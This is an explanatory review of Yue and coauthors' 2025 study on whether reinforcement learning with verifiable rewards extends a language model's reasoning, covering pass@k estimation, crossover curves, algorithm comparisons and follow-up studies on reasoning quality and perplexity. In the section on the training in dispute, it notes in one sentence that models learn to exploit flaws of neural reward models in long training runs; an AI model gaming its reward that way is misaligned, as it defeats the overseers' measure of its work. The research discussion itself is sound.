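# Yang Yue and coauthors on whether reinforcement learning extends a language model's reasoning: claims and methods

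## The question, and how repeated attempts measure what a model can solve

The language models that do best at mathematics and programming owe much of their skill to reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to many problems, a program checks them, and training makes the successful answers more likely. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue, Chen and six colleagues at Tsinghua University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University asked whether a model learns from this training to solve problems it could not solve before, or only to find on the first try what it could already have found with enough tries. They compared models before and after the training, allowing up to 1,024 attempts at a problem, and concluded that it was the second.

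The belief they challenged owes its appeal to what reinforcement learning achieved in the game of Go. In 2016 DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, astonished professionals with its 37th move in a game against Lee Sedol. Presenting the paper at the NeurIPS conference, Yue used that move as an example of a strategy a program had discovered on its own, and asked whether language models had reached their "AlphaGo Moment". There was some reason to think they had. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) described a model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose average accuracy on AIME24 (the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination) rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during reinforcement learning. Its answers grew longer, and it began to check its steps and try alternatives. The company called this "self-evolution", and the revised text of its paper hypothesises that training without human examples to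 imitate favours "novel reasoning capabilities". But the rise in average accuracy doesn't show whether the model learned to solve new problems, because it could have improved that much by becoming reliable on problems it used to solve occasionally.

The paper won a best-paper award at a workshop on AI for mathematics, where Yue gave a talk on it in July 2025. That autumn NeurIPS (2025) named it one of three runners-up behind four best papers. The selection committee praised its "masterfully executed and critically important negative finding" about a widely accepted assumption in the field, and hoped it would encourage researchers to develop new kinds of reinforcement learning.

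### The training in dispute

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) by training on a vast body of text. The trained model gives a probability distribution over continuations, from which one can sample repeatedly. The whole dispute depends on the fact that two samples for the same problem can give different solutions, one right and one wrong.

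Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, comes later. *Tulu 3* (2024), a public recipe for training models after pretraining, introduced the name. Earlier practice used a second neural network, the reward model, to estimate how good an answer was. RLVR replaces it with a function that compares the final number with the known solution or runs the code against tests. A correct answer earns a fixed reward, usually 1, and a wrong one earns 0. DeepSeek-AI's reason for the change was that models learn to exploit the flaws of a neural reward model in long training runs. However, RLVR works only where a program can judge the result. It also doesn't check the chain of thought, the written reasoning before the final answer, so muddled reasoning that reaches the right number earns the full reward.

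In *Tulu 3*, RLVR followed two rounds of fine-tuning, one on examples and one on preferences. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, reinforcement learning started directly from the pretrained model, hence the "Zero" in its name. Zero training makes the experiment cleaner, because any difference between the models before and after must come from the reinforcement learning. Yue's team uses it for their mathematics tests, but their code and vision tests start from instruction-tuned models. So "base model" here means the model just before RLVR, and "trained model" means the same model afterwards.

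The most common algorithm for this is GRPO, group relative policy optimization, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced as a cheaper variant of an older method, PPO. PPO trains a second network, about as large as the model itself, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO does without it. For each problem the model writes a group of G answers with rewards r₁ to r_G, and each answer receives an "advantage":

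Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Training then raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others, with a cap on how much one update can change these probabilities. If 2 answers out of 8 are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. A single right answer among 16 gets +3.87, so rarer successes are reinforced more strongly. If no answer in the group is right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. Every answer is sampled from the model's own distribution, so it is at least plausible that the procedure can only shift probability among answers the model could already produce.

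### Pass@k

Answering this question requires a measure of what a model can solve at all, not just what it usually solves. Yue and coauthors use pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary average accuracy. A model's coverage is the set of problems it solves at least once within a given number of attempts, and the authors call the limit of this coverage the "reasoning capacity boundary".

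Making exactly k attempts per problem and counting the successes gives a figure that swings from run to run. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper on OpenAI's Codex model, popularised a steadier estimate, which Yue's team adopted. Make n attempts, where n is at least k, count the c correct ones, and compute for each problem

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

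and then average over problems. C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k of the n attempts, and C(n − c, k) is the number of picks that contain only failures. The fraction is thus the chance that a random pick of k attempts misses every success.

If a model solves a problem in 2 of 128 attempts, its estimated pass@1 is 2/128, or about 0.016. For pass@64, the fraction of 64-attempt subsets with no correct answer is (64 × 63)/(128 × 127), or about 0.25, so the estimate is about 0.75. The model rarely solves this problem in one attempt but will probably solve it at least once in 64. Plugging the observed success rate into 1 − (1 − c/n)^k instead gives about 0.635. Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased. Its estimates are too low on average because underestimating the success rate raises the estimated chance of failure by more than overestimating it by the same amount lowers it.

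The formula's estimate is less steady at the far end of the curve. When k equals n, it returns 1 for any problem with at least one success and 0 for the rest, without the averaging that steadied the estimate at smaller k. Yue's team set n to the largest k on each curve, typically 128, 256 or 1,024, so the right-hand end of each curve, where the base model's advantage is supposed to appear, is just a count of the problems solved at least once.

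Pass@k also depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are. For one model, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 gave the best pass@1 and 0.8 the best pass@100, since more varied attempts help when only one has to succeed. Comparisons between models therefore depend on the temperature used, and Yue's team set it to 0.6 for both models in their main experiments.

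### How two curves cross

A model with about three times the average accuracy of another can still solve fewer problems when both get many attempts. Suppose the base model solves problem A with probability 0.3 per attempt and problem B with probability 0.02. After training, the model solves A with probability 0.95 but never solves B.

| Attempts (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.160 | 0.475 |
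| 2 | 0.275 | 0.499 |
| 6 | 0.498 | 0.500 |
| 7 | 0.525 | 0.500 |
| 64 | 0.863 | 0.500 |
| 256 | 0.997 | 0.500 |

The trained model reaches nearly its highest score right away, so further attempts add little. The base model solves A within a few attempts, and its score keeps rising as more attempts give it a better chance of solving B. It moves ahead of the trained model at seven attempts, which is the crossover.

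The curves would look much the same if the chance of solving problem B were very small instead of zero. In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, Yang (2026) writes pass@k as 1 − E[(1 − p)^k], where p is the chance of success on one attempt and E is the average over problems. A problem with p = 0.01 has a 0.92 probability of at least one success in 256 attempts. If training lowers p to 0.0001, that probability falls to 0.025, which is almost indistinguishable from the zero that would result if the model could no longer solve the problem. A trained model's lower curve is therefore good evidence that some problems have become harder for it, but much weaker evidence that it has lost the ability to solve them.

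Not every crossing on a graph reflects a real difference. Estimates at neighbouring values of k reuse the same attempts, so bad luck that lowers one point lowers the next ones too, and separate error bars for each point can't show whether a crossing is real. Yang therefore requires evidence, valid for the whole curve at once, that the trained model leads at small k and trails at large k. Nine public trained models, including four that Yue's team had used, were tested with answers limited to between 3,000 and 16,000 tokens. Only one met this standard, narrowly, and none did after a correction for the number of tests. With a limit of 32,000 tokens and 1,060 new problems, two small models did show a real crossover, while the evidence did not support a loss for two larger ones.

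### Is it a fair measure?

In practice, users don't make 1,024 attempts at a problem and use an answer key to pick the right one. Chen and colleagues acknowledged this when they described pass@k as the best of k samples chosen by an oracle that already knows the tests. Pass@k can therefore be much higher than the success rate a user would see. One version of Codex produced a working program within 100 attempts for 77.5% of their problems, but when they chose a single attempt by the probability the model assigned to it, the figure fell to 44.5%.

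Some have therefore suggested that a better measure would be majority voting, which returns the most frequent answer, or best-of-N, which uses a scoring method to choose among N attempts. Yue and colleagues reply on the project's web page that they are studying the limit of what a model can solve and make no claim about practical use. Their reply seems right for that question. In the example above, 256 attempts at problem B would contain about five correct answers. A majority vote would discard them if any wrong answer appeared six times, and a best-of-N score would depend as much on the quality of the selector as on the model. The objection still holds for someone who has to deploy a model, and Yue and colleagues agree that RLVR is useful because it turns pass@k into pass@1.

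A more basic objection is that random typing would also produce a correct proof eventually, so a high pass@k at large k might mean nothing. Yue and coauthors reply that random typing is far less likely to succeed. With a vocabulary of some 30,000 tokens and an answer of 200 tokens, it has a one in 30,000^200 chance of producing a particular text, and that denominator has nearly 900 digits. Many texts would be correct, but far too few to make random success likely. Base models, by contrast, find correct answers within 128 or 1,024 attempts. Yue and coauthors add that the probability of a correct answer also determines what training can discover. If one turns up once in 10,000 or 100,000 attempts, reinforcement learning might find it with millions of samples, but at one in ten billion it almost certainly will not.

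This rules out random typing. It also makes the "boundary" depend on a budget, since what a model "can solve" means what it solves within a number of attempts that is practical for a laboratory, and a larger budget will move the boundary. Lucky guesses at the final answer are still a problem, because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and 1,024 blind guesses would include the right one with probability 0.64. Yue and coauthors therefore also tested code, where a guess is unlikely to pass the unit tests, and read samples of the reasoning by hand.

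### A precedent, and a claim that grew narrower

*DeepSeekMath* had already reported a similar effect when it compared a 7-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH. Reinforcement learning improved majority-vote accuracy but not pass@k. The paper concluded that the gain seemed to come from promoting correct answers that were already among the model's likely ones, "rather than the enhancement of fundamental capabilities". It suggested that the reason might be its own set-up, which used only questions from the earlier fine-tuning data and a simple sampling method. The reward came from a learned reward model, so this was not RLVR in the strict sense.

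Yue and colleagues acknowledge the precedent but note that it covered only one instruction-tuned model and two benchmarks. They added purely pretrained models from several families, code and vision tasks, and a comparison of six training algorithms. They also examined how probable the trained model's solutions already were under the base model, and compared RLVR with distillation, in which a model learns to imitate the reasoning texts of a stronger one. These broader tests suggest that the earlier observation about one model may hold generally.

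Yue and colleagues have since narrowed their claim. In the first version of the paper, in April 2025, they drew a conclusion about RLVR in general. By July, in an abstract for a workshop at the ICML conference, they referred to "the current state of RLVR" and concluded that current training does not elicit fundamentally new reasoning patterns. They kept that restriction in version 5, of November 2025, and named larger-scale training and repeated interaction with an environment as ways past the limit. Asked whether reinforcement learning can never take a model beyond its base, they answer that they are "not making such a strong claim" and that larger models and more data could change the outcome. In his NeurIPS talk, Yue limited the conclusion further, to RLVR in the open-source community.

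The experiments can support only the narrower claim, because testing existing models cannot show what a training method will never do. Some of the bolder language remains, though. The same web page states that all correct solutions of the trained models already exist in the base model's distribution, and calls this proof. The NeurIPS committee praised the paper for showing that RLVR optimizes within the base distribution, and left out the word "current".

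## Results in mathematics, code and visual reasoning

The mathematics tests in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* use models that other groups had trained and released. Most come from SimpleRLZoo, a public collection whose makers applied GRPO to Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B and to Alibaba's Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. They trained the models on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and on the harder MATH set, and rewarded only correct answers. Yue's team added Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B because both did unusually well on AIME24.

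Each model got up to 128 attempts per problem on most of the larger benchmarks and up to 1,024 on small ones such as AIME24, with at most 16,384 tokens per answer. The team chose a temperature of 0.6 because the base model gets worse above 1.0, while the trained model changes little. People usually give a base model a few worked examples to show it the expected format, but the team left them out because they might also have helped it reason. Without them, the base models often produced badly formatted or nonsensical text, so some of the trained models' lead at one attempt may come from having learned the expected format. The base models have this handicap however many attempts they get, which makes their results with many attempts more impressive.

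### Mathematics

The trained models score higher than their base models on every benchmark when each model gets one attempt. The base models catch up somewhere between tens and hundreds of attempts, and then overtake the trained models. On Minerva, which includes many physics problems, the 32B base model leads its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. The 7B base model solves 23 of the 30 AIME24 problems within 1,024 attempts, while its trained version solves 19. On MATH500, a selection of 500 MATH problems, the base model scores 96.0% at 128 attempts and the trained version scores 93.4%. Oat-Zero and DAPO score nearly 30 points higher than their base models on AIME24 with one attempt, but Yue and colleagues report that the base models eventually overtake them too.

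Minerva is the best evidence because many of its answers are expressions that a model is unlikely to guess, and the 9-point margin is large. The AIME24 lead is only four problems, and lucky guesses are more likely on that test.

### Code and images

Luck matters much less in code than in mathematics. Yue's team compared CodeR1-Zero-Qwen2.5-7B, trained for 832 steps on 12,000 programming problems, with the instruction-tuned model it started from. The main benchmark was LiveCodeBench, with 279 problems published between August 2024 and January 2025. They also tested DeepCoder-14B, which they considered the strongest open coding model trained with RLVR. Its starting model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning texts. In both cases the curves showed the same pattern as in mathematics.

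The crossover does not appear in every coding model trained with RLVR. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared AceReason-Nemotron-7B with the distilled 7B model it was trained from. The trained model kept a clear lead on most of six versions of LiveCodeBench, with up to 1,024 attempts. Skywork-OR1-7B, trained from the same distilled model, also stayed ahead on the newest version, and its lead with many attempts came entirely from the medium and hard problems. DeepCoder started from the 14B model in the same distilled family, so the kind of starting model probably doesn't explain the disagreement. Differences in the training recipe seem more likely.

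For visual reasoning, Yue's team trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes images as well as text, on geometry problems with diagrams. They tested it on two visual mathematics benchmarks, MathVista and MathVision, after removing the multiple-choice questions, which are easy to guess. Again, the original model solved more problems than the trained one when k, the number of attempts per problem, was large.

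### Six algorithms and longer training

Released models are hard to compare because their makers used different data, algorithms and amounts of training, so Yue and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with six algorithms (PPO, GRPO, RLOO, ReMax, Reinforce++ and DAPO) on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems. They tested the resulting models on 821 other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH500, which contains a different kind of problem. Some of the algorithms differ mainly in what they compare an answer's reward with. For example, RLOO uses the average reward of the other answers, while ReMax uses the reward of the model's most likely answer. The table shows pass@1 and pass@256 in percent, with two longer GRPO runs at the bottom.

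| Model | Pass@1, Omni-MATH training set | Pass@1, Omni-MATH test set | Pass@1, MATH500 | Pass@256, Omni-MATH training set | Pass@256, Omni-MATH test set | Pass@256, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.9 | 10.2 | 34.5 | 67.2 | 69.1 | 96.2 |
| GRPO, 150 steps | 26.1 | 25.1 | 74.4 | 66.3 | 68.3 | 97.2 |
| PPO | 27.2 | 26.8 | 75.2 | 65.8 | 69.2 | 97.2 |
| ReMax | 24.4 | 23.8 | 73.5 | 65.5 | 67.5 | 96.6 |
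| RLOO | 28.6 | 28.1 | 75.0 | 66.4 | 69.2 | 97.4 |
| Reinforce++ | 28.2 | 28.0 | 75.4 | 67.7 | 69.7 | 96.8 |
| DAPO | 31.4 | 26.5 | 75.6 | 66.1 | 67.0 | 96.4 |
| GRPO, 300 steps | 33.6 | 27.1 | 75.4 | 65.3 | 66.6 | 96.0 |
| GRPO, 450 steps | 42.5 | 28.3 | 76.3 | 64.3 | 63.9 | 95.4 |

Yue and colleagues summarise such results with a "sampling efficiency gap", the base model's pass@256 minus the trained model's pass@1. The gap would be zero if the trained model solved as many problems on its first try as the base model solves in 256 tries. For RLOO on the Omni-MATH test set, the gap is 69.1 − 28.1 = 41.0 points. The paper's text reports 42.6 for RLOO, but that is DAPO's figure. ReMax has the largest gap, 45.3 points.

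Yue's team conclude from gaps above 40 points that all six algorithms are far from optimal. But the gap depends heavily on the benchmark, and on MATH500 it is only about 21 points. The target, the base model's pass@256, is also somewhat inflated because it includes problems the model got right by luck. For those problems, there may be no sound solution for training to make more frequent.

The table doesn't fit the claim that base models overtake trained ones on every benchmark. On MATH500, all six trained models beat the base model at k = 256, scoring 96.4 to 97.4 against 96.2. GRPO falls below it only with longer training. PPO, RLOO and Reinforce++ also beat the base model on the Omni-MATH test set, and Reinforce++ does so on the training set as well. These leads amount to only one to six problems on MATH500 and one to five on the Omni-MATH test set, and the curves might cross beyond 256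 attempts. Still, even a tie at k = 256 would not show a loss of coverage, whereas the SimpleRLZoo version of the same base model did fall behind it on MATH500 with only 128 attempts. Whether coverage shrinks evidently depends on how the model was trained.

Longer training has a clearer effect. Between step 150 and step 450 of GRPO, pass@1 on the training set rises from 26.1 to 42.5 while pass@256 falls from 66.3 to 64.3. On the test set, pass@256 falls further, from 68.3 to 63.9, which leaves the trained model about 43 problems behind the base model. Pass@1 gains only 3.2 points on the test set over the same period, against 16.4 on the training set, so overtraining on a small set of problems is an obvious possible cause. Together, the runs give stronger support to the claim that this training adds no coverage than to the claim that it always removes some.

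Yue's team also changed two settings of the GRPO run. Raising the number of answers per problem from 8 to 32 gives training more chances to find a rare success. This improved pass@128, although the base model still eventually overtook the trained one. The team stopped this run after 220 steps, before it had converged, because they lacked computing power, so some of the benefit may reflect shorter training. The other change was adding a KL penalty, which discourages the model from drifting from the base model's probabilities. Pass@1 stayed about the same, but pass@128 was much lower than without the penalty, even though one might expect the penalty to protect coverage.

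### A test near the frontier

The models tested so far are all small by the standards of the leading laboratories. Yue and colleagues could not test OpenAI's o1 because its base model is not public. They ruled out DeepSeek-R1-Zero because their servers produced only about 50 tokens per second, too slow for hundreds of long attempts per problem. In version 3 of the paper, they tested Magistral Medium, a reasoning model from the French company Mistral that they could query over the internet. Mistral had trained it from Mistral Medium 3 by reinforcement learning alone, so comparing the two models isolates the effect of that training.

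At k = 1 the trained model solved about 7 more problems than its base on AIME24 and about 8 more on AIME25, the following year's test. The difference shrank steadily as k grew. Yue's team took this as a sign that their conclusion also holds near the frontier, but they reported only that the curves converge, not that the base model overtakes the trained one. Convergence is weak evidence on a test with 30 problems, since two strong models will both get close to the maximum score of 100%. Yue's more careful claim in his NeurIPS talk, that trained models do not surpass their base models at large k, is at least consistent with the Magistral result.

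The size of the initial lead is also uncertain. Mistral's report, *Magistral*, gives the gain in pass@1 on AIME24 as "nearly 50%". If that means percentage points, the gain is almost 15 problems, about twice what Yue's team measured. Version 5 of their paper no longer contains the test.

### Did the base models just guess?

The crossover in mathematics is weak evidence about reasoning if base models succeed after many attempts only by luck. To check this, Yue's team took the GSM8K problems that a model answered correctly at least once but in fewer than 5% of its attempts, and read every solution that reached the right answer. The base and trained models each had 25 such problems. At least one of the solutions was sound for 24 of the base model's problems and 23 of the trained model's.

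To remove AIME24 problems that looked guessable, Yue and coauthors asked the 7B base model for answers without reasoning and dropped any problem it occasionally got right. The pass@k curves on the remaining 18 of 30 problems showed the same trend as before. The base model had answered seven of the hardest remaining problems. The team set one aside as ambiguous and found sound reasoning for five of the other six, compared with four of six for the trained model. In the visual tests, both models had sound reasoning for seven of eight problems.

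These checks show that base models sometimes reason their way to an answer they rarely reach. But the samples are very small, and whether reasoning is "sound" is partly a matter of judgement. The paper presents as correct one solution to an AIME24 counting problem about the residents of a town, but it contains two arithmetic errors that cancel out. The model writes 1,924 where the sum is 2,024, and later 805 where it should have 905.

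Wen and colleagues ran the same check on a much larger scale and reached the opposite conclusion. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, uses the same formula as pass@k but counts an attempt as a success only if both the final answer and the reasoning are correct. They had tens of thousands of solutions, too many to read by hand, so they used another language model, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, as the judge. It read each solution three times, checking for missing steps and for errors of calculation, logic or concept, and returned a yes or a no. They later repeated the test with two of OpenAI's open models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, as judges.

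The models under test were DAPO-32B and its base, Qwen2.5-32B. These are the numbers of problems, out of 30, that each solved within 1,024 attempts, counted from the problem-by-problem results with gpt-oss-120b as judge and a majority of its three verdicts deciding:

| | Right answer: trained | Right answer: base | Reasoning also approved: trained | Reasoning also approved: base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
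| AIME24 | 27 | 26 | 23 | 15 |
| AIME25 | 26 | 23 | 23 | 9 |

The two models score similarly when only the final answers are checked, with the trained model still slightly ahead at the last attempt. When the reasoning must also be correct, the base model solves 11 fewer problems on AIME24 and 14 fewer on AIME25, while the trained model solves four and three fewer. On one AIME25 problem, the judge approved none of the base model's 160 solutions with the right answer, but 136 of the trained model's 154. Wen's team also read some of the rejected solutions and agreed with the judge. In one, the base model treated a rhombus as a square and still got the right number. In another, it wrote a short program, never ran it, and gave the correct answer as the program's output.

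The judge approved at least one solution for 7 of the 17 AIME24 problems that the 32B base model answered correctly in fewer than 5% of attempts, compared with the five out of six that Yue's team found. The models differ in size, but a good part of the discrepancy probably arises because Yue's team removed the problems on which guessing works before they read the solutions.

Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the judge is the weak point of their study. The 8B judge's verdicts typically correlate with those of the larger judges at only about 0.7. Agreement is lower on the trained model's solutions, whose errors are subtler and so more likely to get past a judge. The trained model also gives the judge more chances to make that mistake. On one AIME25 problem, it reached the right answer 454 times and the judge approved four of those solutions, about as many as a judge would approve by accident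 if it wrongly passed one flawed solution in a hundred. Ten of the trained model's 46 approved problems had five or fewer approvals. With all such cases excluded for both models, the trained model still leads by 20 to 11 on AIME24 and by 16 to 8 on AIME25.

A bias against short solutions is harder to rule out. The judge's instructions count incomplete justification as an error, and the base model's solutions are much shorter. On the problems used to train DAPO, the median approved solution is 862 tokens long for the base model and 2,266 for the trained model. The judge rejected one of the base model's MATH500 solutions because it gave the correct maximum of an expression without proving that it was the maximum. A contestant who only has to write down a number might leave out that proof, though a mathematician would want it.

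The result is also confined to AIME. On MATH500 and on AMC23, another set of competition problems, the difference between the models is small even when the reasoning is judged. The trained model shows no improvement on Minerva, which Wen's team attributed to DAPO's training only on problems with whole-number answers. They also found no clear difference at large k on AIME between a distilled 7B model and a version of it trained further on mathematics. In the first version of their paper, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) called pass@k itself a flawed measure and reported improvement "for all values of K". In the final version, they limited the claim to suitable training recipes and hard benchmarks new to the model, and they accepted plain pass@k for code.

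Wen and colleagues also explain why rewarding only answers could improve reasoning. Let p be the share of a model's solutions with correct reasoning, α the chance that correct reasoning leads to the right answer, and β the chance that faulty reasoning does. In a large group of answers, GRPO gives correct reasoning an average advantage of (1 − p)(α − β)/σ and faulty reasoning −p(α − β)/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. As long as α is greater than β, training favours correct reasoning, even though it also rewards some lucky guesses. This would explain how a model can lose lucky answers, and with them some of its pass@k, without reasoning any worse. It doesn't show that training creates new reasoning, because GRPO can only reinforce correct solutions that already appear in the samples. When Wen's team repeated the DAPO training, the model came to answer most of its training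 questions correctly almost every time, but for the median question the judge still found faulty reasoning behind about 30% of the correct answers.

Lucky guesses could explain the crossover in plain pass@k on AIME, so it is poor evidence that training reduced a model's reasoning ability. They are a much less convincing explanation for the 9-point difference on Minerva or for the results in code.

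### Did the trained models become too predictable?

RLVR usually lowers a model's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over the possible next tokens. The trained model's attempts are therefore more alike, and this alone might explain why it solves fewer problems than the base model at large k. If so, raising the sampling temperature should recover the missing solutions.

Yue's team raised the sampling temperature of SimpleRLZoo's 7B model to bring its entropy to about the base model's level. On AMC23, raising the temperature from the usual 0.6 to 0.9 increased the entropy from 0.22 to 0.47, and they made similar adjustments on the other benchmarks. Pass@k at large k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Lost randomness therefore accounts for some of the difference, at least for this pair of models, but a higher temperature doesn't remove the rest. However,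 entropy is an average over single tokens, and a model can vary its wording while trying the same method every time, so equal entropy doesn't guarantee that the trained model tries as many different approaches to a problem as the base model does.

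## Whether the base model already contains the trained model's solutions, and how distillation differs

At large k, a trained model could solve fewer problems than its base model but still solve a few that the base model can't. Pass@k can't rule this out because it doesn't show which problems were solved. Yue's team therefore examined the success rate on each problem, the sets of problems the two models solved, and how probable the trained model's answers were under the base model. They concluded that the base model's distribution already contains all the reasoning paths the trained model uses. Their evidence supports the weaker claim that the base model can also solve almost every problem the trained model solves.

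### Success rates on individual problems

Yue's team had the 7B base model and its SimpleRLZoo version attempt every Minerva problem 128 times, then plotted how many problems fell at each success rate for each model. After training, more problems had success rates near 1.0 and fewer had low rates such as 0.1 or 0.2, but more also had a rate of exactly 0. The trained model's higher average therefore seems to come from problems the base model already solved some of the time.

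A histogram doesn't show which problems moved, though. The bar at zero would grow even if training had lifted ten problems from 0 to 0.9, as long as it had dropped fifteen others to 0. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) tracked individual problems in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*. They drew 256 answers to each MATH500 problem from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and from a version trained with RLVR. The base model solved 78 problems in 65 to 128 of its attempts. After training, 65 of these had more than 128 successes and only one had fallen to a lower range. Another 18 problems had between one and four successes before training. Eleven stayed in that range, four rose and three dropped to zero. On training problems that the base model had never solved, the average success rate rose by only half a percentage point.

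This supports the Yue team's explanation of where the gains come from. As with the pass@k curves, it is less clear that training made any problem unsolvable. If a model's true success rate on a problem is 1 in 256, it has a 37% chance of failing all 256 attempts in a new set, so one or more of the three drops could easily have happened without any training.

### Which problems each model solves

In version 3 of their paper, Yue's team sorted the problems by which of the two 7B models solved them at least once. The figures are percentages of the problems in each benchmark.

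| Benchmark | Attempts | Both models | Only the base | Only the trained model | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 1,024 | 63.3 | 13.3 | 0.0 | 23.3 |
| MATH500 | 128 | 92.4 | 3.6 | 1.0 | 3.0 |

On AIME24, the base model solves every problem the trained model solves, and some others. On MATH500, the base model alone solves 18 problems and the trained model alone solves five. When Yue's team gave the base model 1,024 attempts, it solved those five as well. The trained model would probably solve some of the 18 if it also had 1,024 attempts. For code, the team listed the problems each model solved in one stretch of about 50 from LiveCodeBench. Both models solve 19 of them, the base model alone solves four, and the trained model alone solves one.

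Yue and coauthors accurately describe the problems the trained model solves as "nearly a subset" of those the base model solves. But in their summary they state without qualification that the base model can solve the problems the trained model solves, which isn't true of the code results at the number of attempts tested. In his NeurIPS talk, Yue said more carefully that there are "very few problems" only the trained model can solve.

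Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, made the same count for more models and many more problems, including logic, science, factual questions and code. Most of their models got 4,096 or 8,192 attempts at each mathematics problem and 1,024 or 2,048 at the others. OLMo-2-1B got 256 attempts, on mathematics only. These are numbers of problems:

| Trained model | Both models | Only the base | Only the trained model | Neither |
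|---|---|---|---|---|
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 56 | 28 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 86 | 26 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 23 | 8 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, 14B | 2,474 | 23 | 16 | 437 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 761 | 104 | 83 | 599 |

Losses exceed gains in all eight of the comparisons Wu's team made, including these five, although some of the margins are small enough to be due to chance (23 against 16, for example). Every comparison also shows some gains. OLMo's 83 are about a tenth of the problems its trained model solved, but with only 256 attempts, the base model may have narrowly missed many of them. Wu and colleagues calculate that even after 8,192 failures in a row, the success rate could still be as high as 0.037%, at 95% confidence.

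Even if the base model could solve every problem the trained model solves, this would not prove that it already contains the trained model's reasoning paths, because two models can solve the same problem by different methods. Yue's team therefore examined the text of the solutions.

### How expected the trained model's answers are

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a given text, whoever wrote it. For a problem x and an answer Y of T tokens, y₁ to y_T, the perplexity under model m is

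PPL_m(Y | x) = exp( −(1/T) Σ log P_m(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1}) )

where the sum runs over all T tokens. A perplexity of 1 would mean that the model gave every token a probability of 1. At a perplexity of 1.2 the typical token has a probability of 1/1.2, or about 0.83.

Yue's team picked two AIME24 problems at random. The 7B base model and its SimpleRLZoo version each generated 16 answers per problem, and OpenAI's o1 generated eight as an outside comparison. The team computed the perplexity of the answers under the base model. The trained model's answers fell in the lower part of the range covered by the base model's own, so they resemble the text that is most predictable under the base model. The team inferred from this that the base model is highly likely to generate the trained model's answers.

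That inference is too strong for perplexity to support, and it also rests on two problems. Perplexity is an average per token, so predictable padding lowers it. If a 100-token answer has a perplexity of 1.5, adding 100 tokens that restate the question, each with a probability of 0.99, lowers the perplexity to 1.23, even though the longer text is less probable as a whole. A trained model that repeats itself or spells out routine steps would get a low perplexity whatever its key ideas were.

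Low perplexity also doesn't make any particular answer likely. At a perplexity of 1.2, a given answer of 1,000 tokens has a probability of 1.2^−1000, or about 10^−79, so no practical amount of sampling would reproduce it. Each of the base model's own answers of that length is also too improbable to reproduce, so this doesn't show that the trained model's answers are unusual for the base model. How often the base model would follow the same line of reasoning depends on the combined probability of all the texts that follow it, which the perplexity of one text doesn't measure.

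The average can also hide the few tokens on which a solution depends. In *Sparse but Critical*, the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba (2026) compared the next-token probabilities of Qwen2.5-32B with those of two RLVR-trained versions at every position in the trained models' AIME24 answers. The probabilities were almost identical at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL. The team then had the base model write answers with a small fraction of the tokens taken from the trained model, which recovered the gains from training. Inserting a similarly small number of the base model's choices into the trained model's answers reduced accuracy to the base level.

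Suppose a 1,000-token solution depends on five choices to which the base model gives a probability of 0.01 each, and the other tokens have an average perplexity of 1.2. The solution's overall perplexity is 1.23, hardly different from that of a routine answer, yet the base model would make all five choices only once in ten billion attempts.

The Qwen Pilot Team's findings suggest that such an extreme case is unusual. Where the two models differ, training mostly shifts probability among tokens that the base model already ranked as candidates, and seldom introduces new ones. This is better evidence for the Yue team's view than their own perplexity test, because it concerns the decisions that matter. But it doesn't settle how likely the base model is to produce a whole solution. DAPO sometimes overrode the base model's confident predictions, and even ten choices with a probability of 0.2 each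 would occur together only about once in ten million attempts.

Perplexity remains useful for detecting large departures. If the trained model had begun to write quite unlike the base model, its answers would have had high perplexity, and they didn't. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) extends this result to whole benchmarks, with 16 answers per problem. As RLVR proceeded, the trained model's answers became steadily more probable under the base model, while the base model's original answers, both right and wrong, became less probable under the trained model. *SAGE* (2026) uses the two-problem design to compare training methods, with 64 answers per model. A method designed to encourage exploration produced more high-perplexity answers than ordinary GRPO did. These answers may not contain new reasoning, since muddled text also has high perplexity.

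Scoring the same text under both models avoids the problem of padding, because any padding is the same for both. Wu and colleagues did this with solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4. On problems that only the base model had solved, these solutions were less predictable under the trained model. For Sonnet's AIME24 solutions, perplexity rose from 1.70 to 2.12. On the few olympiad problems that only the trained model had solved, perplexity fell from 1.65 to 1.38 for Sonnet's solutions and from 1.41 to 1.28 for DeepSeek-R1's. Training seems to have brought the model closer to a working solution there, as well as a right answer.

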